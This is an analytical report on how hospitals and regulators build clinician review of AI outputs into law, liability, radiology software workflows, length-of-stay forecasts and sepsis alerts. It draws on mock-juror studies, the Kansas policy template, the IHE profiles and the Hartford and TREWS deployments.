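Suppose a doctor approves 200 AI outputs in a row, spending ten seconds on each and changing none. She would be treated very differently depending on which of the rules above applied.

| Rule | What it requires | Would her approvals satisfy it? |
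|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A real human part in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Probably not |
| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement", unless an exception applies | Probably not |
| AI Act Article 14 | A system that people can oversee | Yes, if the design allows proper oversight |
| AI Act Article 26 | A competent, trained and supported overseer with authority | On paper; doubtful if her workload forces the pace |
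| French health code | An informed patient, and access to data and results | Possibly |
| FDA review test | Software that enables independent review | Her conduct is irrelevant |
| US non-discrimination rule | Efforts by the hospital to find and reduce bias | Her conduct is irrelevant |
| California SB 1120 | Individual consideration before an insurer refuses care | Almost certainly not |
| Texas SB 1188 | Review of AI-created records to the board's standards | Unlikely for a complex record |
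| Joint Commission and CHAI | Governance, monitoring and training | Yes, if the hospital does these |
| Radiology draft | A qualified physician who judges the output, and a log | Not in substance, and the log would show the pattern |

An experienced radiologist can sometimes dismiss an obviously false mark in a few seconds, so speed alone doesn't prove that this doctor wasn't really checking. To show that, a regulator would need both the logs and an audit of her cases.

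### Who is liable

A patient who sues for malpractice generally must show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Regulatory compliance may help the defence but doesn't guarantee that it succeeds. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the human professional responsible when AI acts as an assistant. Doctors might also become liable for failing to use AI once it is standard in their field. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* cites a 2018 notice from Japan's health ministry that similarly treats AI as a tool and leaves final diagnostic responsibility with the physician.

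Few malpractice cases produce a public judgment, so researchers have turned to mock jurors. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 laypeople accounts of a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions: one with no AI, one in which AI also missed the finding, one in which AI caught it, and two that added the AI's error rates. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in the brain bleed case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the account mentioned no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

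Some participants learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Among those who read that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, knowing this rate reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI gets everything right unless they are told how often it errs.

Error rates matter even more for a radiologist who rejects a flag. Rejecting a flag from the hypothetical lung tool described earlier is correct 96% of the time. But nobody sues over a rejected false alarm, so a jury would see only a case from the other 4%, in which the software was right and the radiologist therefore looks careless.

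The order of work also seems to affect how people judge liability. In a second experiment by the same group, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the AI result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found that she had breached her duty when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice. The university describes this as "almost 50% more likely", but the percentages work out at about 40%.

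In both versions she missed the bleed and the patient suffered the same brain damage. The second reading reduced the blame without catching the error, so a hospital that chose its workflow on legal advice could adopt a procedure that looks careful in court but does little for patients. This comparison doesn't show whether reading first improves accuracy.

Blame can also fall on the hospital. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which participants judged a hospital whose care had injured a patient. In the first, with 299 people, the average rating of the hospital's responsibility was 5.80 when AI acted alone, 5.10 when a doctor and AI worked together and 4.67 when a doctor acted alone. The second, with 602 people, split collaboration into three kinds, which Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's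 AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* defines by the doctor's role. In "autonomous" collaboration the doctor has only a limited oversight role, in "sequential" the doctor reviews or builds on the AI's output, and in "interactive" the doctor integrates that output into an independent assessment.

| Who handled the case | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of a complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
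|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor only | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Sequential collaboration, which most people would picture as clinician review, did very little to protect the hospital. Its ratings for responsibility, complaints and legal action were all significantly higher than those for a doctor alone and not significantly different from those for AI alone. Interactive collaboration lowered the responsibility and complaint ratings to about the level of a doctor alone. The evidence that it reduced legal action was weaker, because the difference from AI alone fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Participants were saying what they would do after reading a short story, and real patients may never learn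 which kind of collaboration took place.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports how 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians judged a doctor who had received treatment advice from an AI. The physicians stood in for the court-appointed experts on whom German courts rely heavily. Everyone read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

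In the American averages, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI agreed and 5.03 if it didn't. Doctors who gave the non-standard dose scored 5.16 if the AI agreed and 4.74 if it didn't. The difference was 0.42 points in both cases. German physicians also rated a doctor who departed from the standard dose clearly higher when the AI supported the decision, but German laypeople made almost no distinction in that case.

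The mock jurors were more forgiving than the head of a leading malpractice insurer. Richard Anderson of The Doctors Company told Medical Economics (2026) that if a doctor follows AI advice against the standard of care and the outcome is bad, the doctor has violated that standard "by definition". But an insurer also has to consider expert witnesses, settlements and appeals, which the experiment did not include.

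### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a largely automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

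The objection applies closely to clinician review, as the Philips mammography threshold showed. Doctors interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* accepted final responsibility but pointed out that they don't control how the tools are designed or how they work. Patients in the same study still wanted a doctor to be answerable, and one said, "There has to be a physician behind it."

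Under negligence law, a doctor is liable only for falling short of what a reasonable colleague would have done, so she should not be liable for an error that no reasonable reviewer could have caught. The juror experiments give this some support. When the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, participants blamed the radiologist no more than when there was no AI (50% against 56%, a gap that could easily be chance with at most about 270 people per version). They blamed the radiologist more when she had disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right.

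This problem differs from Elish's and may be worse for clinician review. A doctor who fears this penalty has a reason to accept flags she believes are wrong, which defeats the purpose of her review. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology experiments, says that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests. Agreeing with the software is still risky for the radiologist, since half the participants found against one whose software had also missed the bleed.

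Hospitals and manufacturers can also share the liability. Palmieri and colleagues suggest that a doctor could use the Joint Commission's guidance in her defence, since under it governance and monitoring are the hospital's job. In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can presume a defect where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. American patients often have a harder time holding manufacturers liable. In most states, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor has met its duty to warn the patient, so having a clinician between the software and the patient may protect the manufacturer.

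Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose that everyone with a stake in the system voluntarily take on some responsibility, even for harms they aren't strictly to blame for. The idea is attractive for a hospital that wants to keep its staff, but people may not keep a voluntary promise once the first large claim is made. Spreading responsibility could also weaken the check itself. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* raises the possibility that clinicians who feel less personally accountable will look less carefully at what the AI recommends.

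## How do hospitals write clinician review into policy and imaging software?

Few laws require a clinician to examine every AI output, so a hospital that wants this rule usually has to write it itself. *The AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals*, published in August 2026 by the Kansas Health Institute (KHI), a nonprofit policy research group, has 19 core sections and five optional modules, including one for diagnostic and radiology AI. Hospitals complete it by ticking boxes and filling in job titles. They can leave boxes empty, so the template shows what a thorough policy might contain, not what hospitals in Kansas do.

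### The Kansas template

The template sorts uses of AI into three tiers. Tier A covers patient care, clinical decisions and identifiable health data. It includes software that flags or reorders scans, and a licensed clinician must review every output of a Tier A tool. Tier B covers operations such as staff scheduling, and Tier C covers internal tasks such as checking grammar. Capacity planning counts as Tier B only if the software uses no patient-level data, so Joseph's length-of-stay model, which runs on individual records, would belong in Tier A. KHI's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) advises hospitals to choose the higher tier when in doubt.

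Staff may use a tool only if it appears in the hospital's register, which lists each tool's purpose, tier, known limitations, oversight owner and last review date. The register also covers AI bundled with the electronic health record. KHI notes in the companion guide that vendors don't always label such features as AI. Registering them matters because a hospital can't organise review of outputs it doesn't know its software produces.

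Before using a Tier A tool, a clinician must complete training and get written approval, which under the companion guide comes from the chief medical officer or a delegate. The template also limits these tools to staff who could do the same task without AI. For example, a resident should be able to interpret a basic chest X-ray unaided before relying on software to interpret one, since otherwise the resident would have no good grounds for rejecting a flag.

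The central rule for imaging requires a qualified clinician to review and validate every flag, change of priority and AI reading before it influences care. If the clinician and the software disagree, the companion guide gives the clinician's judgment precedence. A separate module on alerts lets clinicians override the AI without penalty or a recorded reason, and the chief medical officer periodically reviews the pattern of overrides. Not requiring a reason removes some of the paperwork that discourages disagreement, but it also means the medical officer sees the number of overrides without the reasons for them.

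The rule is hard to apply to triage tools. A triage tool affects care as soon as it moves one scan up the queue and pushes others back, before a clinician has looked at any of them. Read literally, the rule would forbid the ordinary use of these tools. Another clause requires specific approval for automated prioritisation without "real-time clinical oversight", which implies that prioritisation with such oversight is acceptable. KHI doesn't define the phrase, so a hospital would have to decide whether it covers a radiologist glancing at the queue now and then.

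Where AI reads images alone, a hospital can tick a box that requires a specific clinical privilege, meaning formal permission for a practitioner to do a certain kind of work. KHI strongly recommends this if any tool issues interpretations, even "preliminary" ones, that no radiologist or pathologist has reviewed. That seems right, since an emergency doctor may act on a preliminary reading overnight. But a privilege only settles who may use the tool and who is responsible for it, without requiring anyone to look at the scan. This option also conflicts with the rule that a clinician must review every diagnostic output, unless the emergency doctor counts as the qualified reviewer.

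The template defines "human-in-the-loop" as a qualified person reviewing and approving an output, but it doesn't specify what the person has to look at, in what order, or how many outputs one person may review in a shift. It also provides a sentence for the patient's record saying that the decision was "made independently by the attending physician based on full clinical assessment". If the record system inserts that sentence automatically, it will appear in every chart whether or not the physician made an independent judgment.

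Mount Sinai Health System, a large hospital group in New York, already has a policy in force that is looser about individual outputs. Its *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) says users must be able to override AI decisions, but it requires validation of outputs only "in some cases", which it doesn't list. The policy is stricter about documentation. Clinicians who use AI to create a patient's record must check it for accuracy and completeness and then sign it. The policy also requires a performance review of every patient-care tool at least quarterly for the first 24 months and at least once a year after that. Mount Sinai therefore relies more on monitoring than the Kansas template does, but a quarterly review comes too late to help a patient whose scan the AI has just misread.

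Survey evidence suggests that practice has lagged behind policies like these. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that 44% of 491 respondents to a survey in the summer of 2022 used AI imaging tools for clinical purposes. Use was higher at hospitals with more than 100 beds (54%) than at smaller ones (35%). Among hospitals with FDA-cleared tools, 82% used them to interpret or analyse images and 48% to prioritise worklists. Pew also asked these hospitals how they had assessed their tools.

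| Step | For all tools | For some | For none | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained information about training and validation data | 34% | 20% | 13% | 23% |
| Tested on images from their own patients | 26% | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Ran a pilot before wide use | 26% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| Consulted hospitals already using the tool | 28% | 18% | 16% | 26% |

About a fifth of the hospitals that Pew Charitable Trusts surveyed had tested none of their tools on their own patients' images. Once the tools were in use, 31% of the hospitals monitored them at set intervals, 34% did so periodically or when problems arose, and 23% did no monitoring. Some respondents may have answered "not sure" because of their role, since the survey included managers and IT staff as well as radiologists. The figures are four years old and don't cover how often clinicians reviewed individual outputs.

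### One CT scan, from scanner to signed report

Software can enforce parts of a policy that staff might otherwise forget or ignore. Suppose a patient has a chest CT. The scanner sends the images to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), where radiologists view scans, and a server running the AI receives a copy. Most of these systems exchange files in DICOM, the standard format for medical images and related documents. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an organisation, publishes "profiles", which are agreed ways for products from different companies to use such standards together. In IHE's *AI Results* profile, the AI software packages its results, the PACS stores them with the scan, and an image display shows them to the radiologist.

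The format of an AI's results determines whether a reviewer can accept some findings and reject others. An AI that marks three nodules can send them as a DICOM structured report, which has coded entries for each nodule's position, diameter and volume. It can also send a picture with the marks drawn into it, or a PDF. Under IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), a reviewer can accept or reject the entries in a structured report one by one if each has its own identifier, but must accept or reject a picture or PDF as a whole. A radiologist who agrees with only two of the three marks on a picture can't record that.

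Sending a result helps even when the AI finds nothing. IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022) includes a standard way to record that a finding is absent, partly to distinguish a negative result from a failed run. Without such an entry, a scan the AI cleared looks the same as one it never analysed because the server crashed.

The PACS can then hold the structured report as a draft. Under DICOM (2026), each report has a flag set to either "unverified" or "verified". A verified report must name a person who accepts responsibility for it and give that person's organisation and the date and time. The report must also be marked complete, although DICOM (2022) gives a box that the user ticks as one example of how software might handle this.

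The flag doesn't block anything by itself. IHE says a PACS could hide unreviewed AI results from everyone outside radiology, but it leaves the choice to each hospital, in part because emergency staff might need early access. Other software, including decision-support systems and programs that create reports, can also take results straight from the PACS. In the 2022 profile, IHE says that sending unreviewed AI results about strokes or lung clots directly to the specialist who would treat them is potentially risky or against policy, but the profile doesn't prevent it.

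Next, the radiologist opens the scan and reviews the AI's findings. The 2022 profile left out buttons for accepting and rejecting results, but the 2025 profile added a standard way to record those decisions. Suppose she rejects one of the three nodules as a scar, accepts the second, corrects the diameter of the third and adds a fourth that the AI missed. The software creates a new structured report of the three confirmed nodules, including the one she added, stores the status of each finding, and has the PACS hide the original report. Doctors who open the scan later see only the confirmed findings, while quality staff can still retrieve the rejected one.

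The profile standardises how software records a decision but not how anyone reaches it. IHE explicitly leaves out any process for making sure the ratings are correct. The assessor can be another piece of software, such as a program that compares the AI's findings with the radiologist's written report, so "accepted" may not mean that a person looked at the finding. A "verified" DICOM structured report always carries a person's name because, for now, only a human can verify one.

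When a hospital uses the same records to measure the AI, the IHE profile counts accepted and modified findings as correct, rejected ones as false alarms and added ones as misses. Findings that nobody marks as wrong can automatically count as accepted. A radiologist who accepts everything and adds nothing would therefore give the tool a perfect record. IHE cautions that the profile doesn't supply the processes needed for gold-standard ratings.

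One of its proposed warning measures has another flaw. The "prevalence of correct results" is the number of accepted findings divided by the number of accepted plus modified findings, which leaves out rejected findings. If radiologists accept 8 findings, modify 2 and reject 90, the measure is 80%. The matching measure for incorrect results would be 920%, so a hospital would notice the problem if it tracked both measures, but not if it tracked only the first.

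Finally, the radiologist signs the report. Reporting systems normally won't release a final report without a signature, and the Kansas template makes the radiologist of record fully accountable for the report's contents. This is the strictest control in the process, but its effect depends on who wrote the text. A radiologist who starts with a blank page has to look at the scan to write the report, but if the AI has already filled in "6 mm nodule, right upper lobe", she can sign without looking. More signatures don't necessarily help. A later edition of the standard, DICOM (2026), includes an example of a document that a detection device writes, a technologist attests and a physician verifies. The technologist and the physician could each assume that the other had checked it against the images.

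| Step | What the software forces | Could someone do it without looking at the scan? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding AI results as drafts | A delay, if the PACS hides drafts | Yes, by verifying them unread |
| Accept or reject button | A click | Yes |
| Correcting an outline or measurement | Work on the image itself | Hardly, but nobody has to make a correction |
| "Verified" status | A named person's attestation | Yes |
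| Signing a report that AI has filled in | A named radiologist's signature | Yes |
| Signing a report the radiologist wrote | A description of the scan, then a signature | Only by inventing it or pasting in a stock "normal" text |
| Hiding AI results until the radiologist records a reading | A reading made without the AI | Only by entering a careless one |

The last two steps make clinicians much more likely to examine the image themselves, because they withhold the AI's answer. The other steps add a click or record a name, which helps establish later who was responsible but does little to make that person examine the image.

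Hospitals also can't get all of this by buying one product. *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) lists seven IHE profiles that together make up an AI-supported reporting workflow. IHE issued the 2025 assessment profile for trial use, so vendors were still testing it. At these testing events, a monitor sits at each image display and checks whether it shows AI results as required, according to IHE Europe's *AIR_Test_Data*. A product can pass without evidence that radiologists using it catch errors.

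### When the radiologist sees the result

The order in which AI and a radiologist read an image affects which mistakes the radiologist can catch. Brady and colleagues list several ways to combine AI with a human reader, including triage, concurrent reading, second reading, replacing one of two human readers with AI, and comparing AI output with reports that radiologists have already signed. The table shows what happens to one missed nodule and one false alarm under each arrangement.

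| Arrangement | The AI misses a nodule | The AI flags a harmless scar |
|---|---|---|
| Triage tool | The scan waits its turn, and then the radiologist reads it in full | The scan jumps the queue and others wait longer |
| Concurrent reader | The radiologist can find the nodule by searching beyond the marks | The radiologist sees the mark at once and can dismiss it |
| Second reader | The radiologist has already searched the scan without marks | The radiologist compares the mark with her own reading |
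| AI as one of two readers | Only one person has a chance to find it, unless she and the AI disagree | A disagreement sends the scan to an arbiter |
| Background check | The software can log a miss if the signed report mentions the nodule | Someone rechecks a correct report |

False alarms are easier to catch than misses in every row, because only a false alarm produces a mark or a disagreement for someone to examine. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, the AI missed five nodules, or one in every 2,000 scans. A radiologist who read 40 such scans a day would encounter one of these misses about every 50 working days, and would notice it only if she found the nodule herself. In the same period she would see almost 500 false alarms. She would learn from daily use that the tool flags too much, but very little about what it overlooks.

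With a **triage tool**, a miss mainly causes delay. The tool in the example flags about a quarter of all scans, so a scan with a missed finding could wait behind all of those. A few hours' delay can matter for a brain bleed, though it rarely does for a lung nodule. Even if the radiologist then reports the bleed correctly, her report won't show that the scan should have been first. To discover the delay, someone would have to compare the AI's output with when radiologists opened the scans.

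A **concurrent reader** shows the AI's marks during the radiologist's first look, so she doesn't have to read the scan twice. But she always knows what the AI marked when she searches the scan. If she misses an unmarked nodule, nobody can tell from the record whether she would have found it unaided.

A **second reader**, like the nodule tool in Joseph's pilot, avoids this by showing its marks only after she has formed a view. She can still make a mistake afterwards by dismissing a correct mark or dropping a real nodule she had found because the AI didn't mark it. IHE accepts that results from a tool approved only as a second reader shouldn't appear at the start, but it decided not to include the approved use in the result file. The hospital therefore has to set up the display to hide the marks at first, and one wrong setting would make the tool a concurrent reader.

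**AI as one of two readers** suits programmes where two people already read each scan and a third settles disagreements, as in many European breast-screening services. When the human and the AI both call a scan clear, nobody looks again, so the number of missed findings depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose the radiologist misses 10 of the 100 nodules in the example and the AI misses five. Together they would miss 0.5% of nodules if their errors are unrelated, but 5% if the radiologist also misses all five that the AI misses. Two radiologists who each miss 10% would together miss between 1% and 10%, so replacing one of them with AI could reduce or increase the number of missed nodules. The third reader could also have much more work, because most of the AI's 2,475 false flags would become disagreements.

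In a **background check**, the radiologist reads the scan and signs the report without seeing the AI's output. Software then compares the report with that output and sends disagreements to someone for another look. IHE describes a similar sequence, in which an automated assessment follows the human one and may lead to a revision. The AI can't influence the first reading, and the hospital can list the tool's misses by finding nodules that were reported without a matching AI mark. But the software has to interpret free text correctly, including phrases such as "known nodule, unchanged". Corrections also come after the report has gone out, and the patient may already be at home.

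None of the five arrangements reveals a nodule that both the radiologist and the AI overlook. The miss produces no mark, disagreement or log entry, so the hospital learns of it only if the patient has another scan or becomes ill. But in all five, a radiologist still reads every scan in full. Brady and colleagues also mention a first-reader mode, in which the AI reads each scan first. If radiologists then opened only the flagged scans, no radiologist would check the rest.

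### Several tools, one radiologist

Radiologists may have to look in several places for results from different AI tools. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist opening a chest CT that three tools have analyzed. One has written its findings into the PACS, another has posted a risk score in its own worklist, and the third requires a separate login. Each tool defines "urgent" differently, and the results arrive at different points in the reading. The article's main source heads a company that sells software to combine such results, so he has a reason to stress the problem. But Brady and colleagues, whose statement promotes no product, also warn that a growing number of complex interfaces makes AI tools less useful and less acceptable to radiologists.

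In the Pew Charitable Trusts survey, 82% of hospitals with FDA-cleared imaging AI used only one or two such products in 2022. Adding more creates work even if each is fairly accurate. Suppose a hospital uses three tools, each for a different condition and each with a specificity of 90%. If their errors are unrelated, 27% of patients with none of the conditions will get at least one false flag. With five tools, the share is 41%.

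Scores from different tools are also hard to compare. IHE found no agreed definition of an AI result's "confidence" or "certainty", so 80% from one product may not mean the same as 80% from another. It notes that some users take finely graded scores too literally, and that one approach is to show only "certain" or "uncertain". These labels are easier to read but hide how close a finding came to the cut-off.

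Software that combines results can save the radiologist from logging in to each tool separately, but it adds another automated step that can go wrong. In an example from IHE, three companies' tools analyse the same scan and a fourth program works out the majority result. If two tools miss a nodule and the third finds it, the majority result is that there is no nodule. The radiologist can still open the three separate results, but she has little reason to when the summary is negative.

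An AI result can also arrive after the radiologist has signed the report. For example, a radiologist might sign at 10:02 and a flag for a brain bleed might appear at 10:09. The 2022 profile doesn't cover this situation, and IHE notes that whether a PACS alerts anyone depends on local policy. The Kansas template requires a clinician to review the flag before it influences care. An unopened flag doesn't influence care, so the hospital could comply with its own policy while the bleed went untreated.

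## How is review built into length-of-stay forecasts and risk alerts?

A nurse has no scan to check a forecast of "four more days" against. She can see that the patient still needs oxygen and walks with a frame, but patients in similar condition can go home after two days or after ten.

Suppose stays on her ward vary with a standard deviation of five days and the model has an R² of 0.5, about the middle of the range in Joseph's pilot. The typical error is then about 3.5 days. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of patients with a forecast of four more days will leave between half a day and seven and a half days after the forecast.

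One patient's actual length of stay does little to show whether the model is wrong. If a patient leaves after seven days, the forecast was off by three, which is within this model's normal error. If the model underestimated stays by a full day on average, the ward would have to follow about 100 patients to detect it reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level).

Staff also change the outcome by acting on the forecast. If a case manager reads "four more days" and books home care for the fourth day, the patient will probably leave then, and the forecast will look accurate. If the forecast had been six days, she might have booked care for the sixth. Risk alerts have the opposite problem, because successful treatment can make a correct alert look false.

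A model trained on past discharges also learns when the hospital sends people home, which isn't always when they are ready. If patients often wait over a weekend for a physiotherapist, the model will predict that they stay until Monday. Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues found in *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) that the day of the week and the number of patients leaving the ward that day often affected their models' predictions.

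Published research on these models is limited. Gokhale, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital length of stay prediction tools for all hospital admissions*, reviewed 39 studies and rated their overall quality as low. Only two had tested a model on patients from outside the setting where it was developed. For a new population, the review's 95% prediction interval for the AUROC ran from 0.60 to 0.80, so a model that a hospital buys could be useful or not much better than chance.

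A clinician can check the facts behind a length-of-stay forecast and the plan based on it, but she can't confirm that a forecast of, say, four days is right.

### The Hartford tool

Na and colleagues describe a tool used at Hartford HealthCare, a network of seven hospitals in Connecticut. It estimates each patient's chance of leaving the hospital within 24 or 48 hours, of entering or leaving intensive care, and of dying or going to a hospice. It also predicts where the patient will probably go after discharge, but it mostly doesn't forecast a number of days. By April 2023, more than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers were using it in their daily review of patients.

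The software copies patient records at midnight and has new predictions ready at about 8 a.m. A patient gets a green alert if the chance of discharge exceeds 25% for the next 24 hours or 40% for the next 48. A red alert appears if the risk of death or hospice care exceeds 20%, or if it has changed by more than 10 percentage points since the day before. For example, one patient got a red alert when this risk rose from 2% to 24% overnight. The patient went home four days later, after two mornings of green alerts.

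Hartford's staff helped choose these thresholds. The green alert originally required a 50% chance of discharge. At the main hospital, 70% of those alerts would have been correct, but they would have covered only 60% of discharges. After three months the medical team asked for more alerts, and the new thresholds raised coverage to 75% but lowered the share of correct alerts to 62%. Reviewers now have to remember that a patient with a green alert may be more likely to stay than leave, since a 41% chance of discharge is enough to trigger one.

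The review takes place at progression rounds, where doctors and nurses go through each patient on the ward and enter an expected discharge date. Siwicki (2026), in *Health system slashes LOS with Epic-linked AI predictive analytics*, reports that the teams compare this date with the AI's prediction and discuss any mismatch. That seems a sensible way to use a forecast nobody can verify, because it is useful to know why the two disagree. The reason may be a missing test result or an insurer that hasn't replied.

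Na and colleagues compared doctors' predicted discharge dates with the green alerts before discussion of mismatches could have influenced either. The table shows the results for discharge within 48 hours at the main hospital. The two approximate figures are calculated from the others, on the assumption that all the figures describe the same patients.

| Who predicts discharge | Predictions that came true | Discharges predicted |
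|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 50% | 68% |
| Green alert | 62% | 75% |
| Both | 72% | about 55% |
| Either one | about 49% | 88% |

In the table, the green alert alone beats the doctor alone in both columns, but neither rule that combines the two does. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that combining them allows more discharges and fewer readmissions "simultaneously". A team that waits until both agree will be right more often but miss almost half of the discharges, while a team that acts on either will find most discharges but be wrong about half the time. A prediction counts as "came true" if the patient left, whether or not leaving was wise.

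Clinicians can click on a prediction to see which facts raised or lowered it. One patient had a predicted 24% risk of death, compared with an average of 7%. Age added 6 points and a high fall-risk score added 5. Doctors reviewing these explanations noticed that the models relied heavily on variation in red blood cell size, which the doctors hadn't been using much. After reading research that supported the link, they agreed to include it in their own assessments. This may well have improved their judgment, but it also made their judgment less independent of the models.

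The models lack some information that the ward has. Na and colleagues give as examples a score for alcohol withdrawal, conversations about palliative care, pending approvals from care facilities and anything that happens after midnight. In the pilot, doctors wrote comments when a patient had a high predicted chance of discharge but wasn't ready, and the developers used the comments to improve the models. Local work like this matters because the main hospital's model did poorly when the team tried it at three of the other hospitals. Each hospital now has its own model.

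### What the 0.67 days measures

Na and colleagues report that the tool shortened the average stay by 0.67 days. They compared 15 wards that had fully adopted it with 12 that had not, using data from mid-January to mid-April of each year.

| Average stay in days | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 wards that adopted the tool | 4.76 | 5.10 | 4.98 |
| 12 comparison wards | 4.96 | 5.40 | 5.85 |

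Between 2021 and 2023, the average stay rose by 0.22 days on the wards that adopted the tool and by 0.89 days on the comparison wards. The tool's estimated benefit is the difference between these increases, 0.67 days. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the tool the average stay on the adopting wards would also have risen by 0.89 days, to 5.65 days. If the comparison starts in 2022, the estimated benefit is 0.57 days.

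The assumption is questionable because the hospitals chose which wards went first. Four of the 12 comparison wards were in a hospital without regular progression rounds, and a structured discussion of every patient each morning might have kept stays down without any AI. Five of the comparison wards were cardiology wards, compared with one of the 15 adopting wards. However, some doctors on the comparison wards also used the predictions, which would make the estimate too low.

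Patients who had a green alert before leaving were 3.07 percentage points less likely to return within 30 days than those without one, and 1.13 points less likely to return within seven days. These figures show that the tool gave green alerts to patients who were safer to discharge. But they come from January to April 2022, which the paper describes as before the models went into production, so they can't show what happens when an alert leads a team to send someone home earlier. To find that out, Hartford would need to compare readmissions on the adopting wards before and after the tool arrived.

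Later accounts are more modest. The refereed version, *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at Hartford HealthCare*, reports a reduction of 0.63 days and lowers the expected annual benefit from $55–72 million to $52–67 million. It also reports that doctors now start the administrative work for discharge earlier, which could plausibly shorten stays without sending patients home before they are well. In 2026, Daniel Kombert, a Hartford physician and co-author of the 2023 paper, told Siwicki that stays were about 5% shorter than before the tool. He credited the tool together with standardised rounds, dates set by physicians and assigning doctors to particular wards.

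A 5% fall is about a quarter of a day on a five-day stay. Both figures could be right, since one uses the earlier average as its baseline and the other uses a projected increase. Hartford also has a commercial interest in the result, because it and Dimitris Bertsimas, another of the paper's authors, created the company behind the tool.

### Confirm, dismiss or wait

Clinicians need to answer a sepsis alert within hours, so some hospitals build the review into the alert. Johns Hopkins researchers developed TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which prompts a doctor or other qualified clinician to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives. The screen lists the measurements the model used and puts a star beside the most important ones.

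Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone, because clinicians wanted something they could verify at the bedside. An earlier alert might save time, but the doctor would have little evidence for accepting or rejecting it.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who used the system. None fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed limits, like the alert it replaced. Their limited understanding didn't bother them much. They judged the system by experience, colleagues' recommendations and published tests, and said they relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with it. Several also worried that staff would come to rely on such tools and stop assessing patients properly.

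Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 hospital visits, and clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours. Henry and colleagues write that most systems get responses to only 6–45% of alerts or need dedicated staff. Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

A response rate measures how often someone answered, but not whether the answer was right. For TREWS, the accuracy of the answers can also be estimated, because researchers later classified each visit using the patient's records. Several numbers in this table are approximate because they come from published percentages.

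| What happened | Sepsis, according to the records | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed the alert | 5,388 | about 5,260 |
| Clinician evaluated but did not confirm it | about 2,210 | about 15,390 |
| Nobody evaluated the alert | about 430 | about 2,910 |
| No alert | 1,772 | about 436,060 |

Clinicians declined to confirm about 75% of the false alarms they evaluated, but they also failed to confirm 29% of the correct alerts they evaluated. About half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients later classified as not having sepsis. The system gave no alert for 1,772 patients with sepsis. Clinicians may have found many of these patients unaided, but the confirm-or-dismiss screen could not help.

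These rates may count some correct decisions as errors. The question on the screen was whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so a doctor could correctly dismiss an alert at noon for someone who developed sepsis that night. The later classification also contains mistakes. Still, the pattern of dismissals is a little worrying. Among patients with sepsis who went on to receive at least four days of antibiotics (or antibiotics until death or transfer), clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert in the evening or at night, and when the patient was younger or lacked key symptoms. A correct alert should be most useful for patients without typical symptoms, since a doctor is less likely to recognise their sepsis without it.

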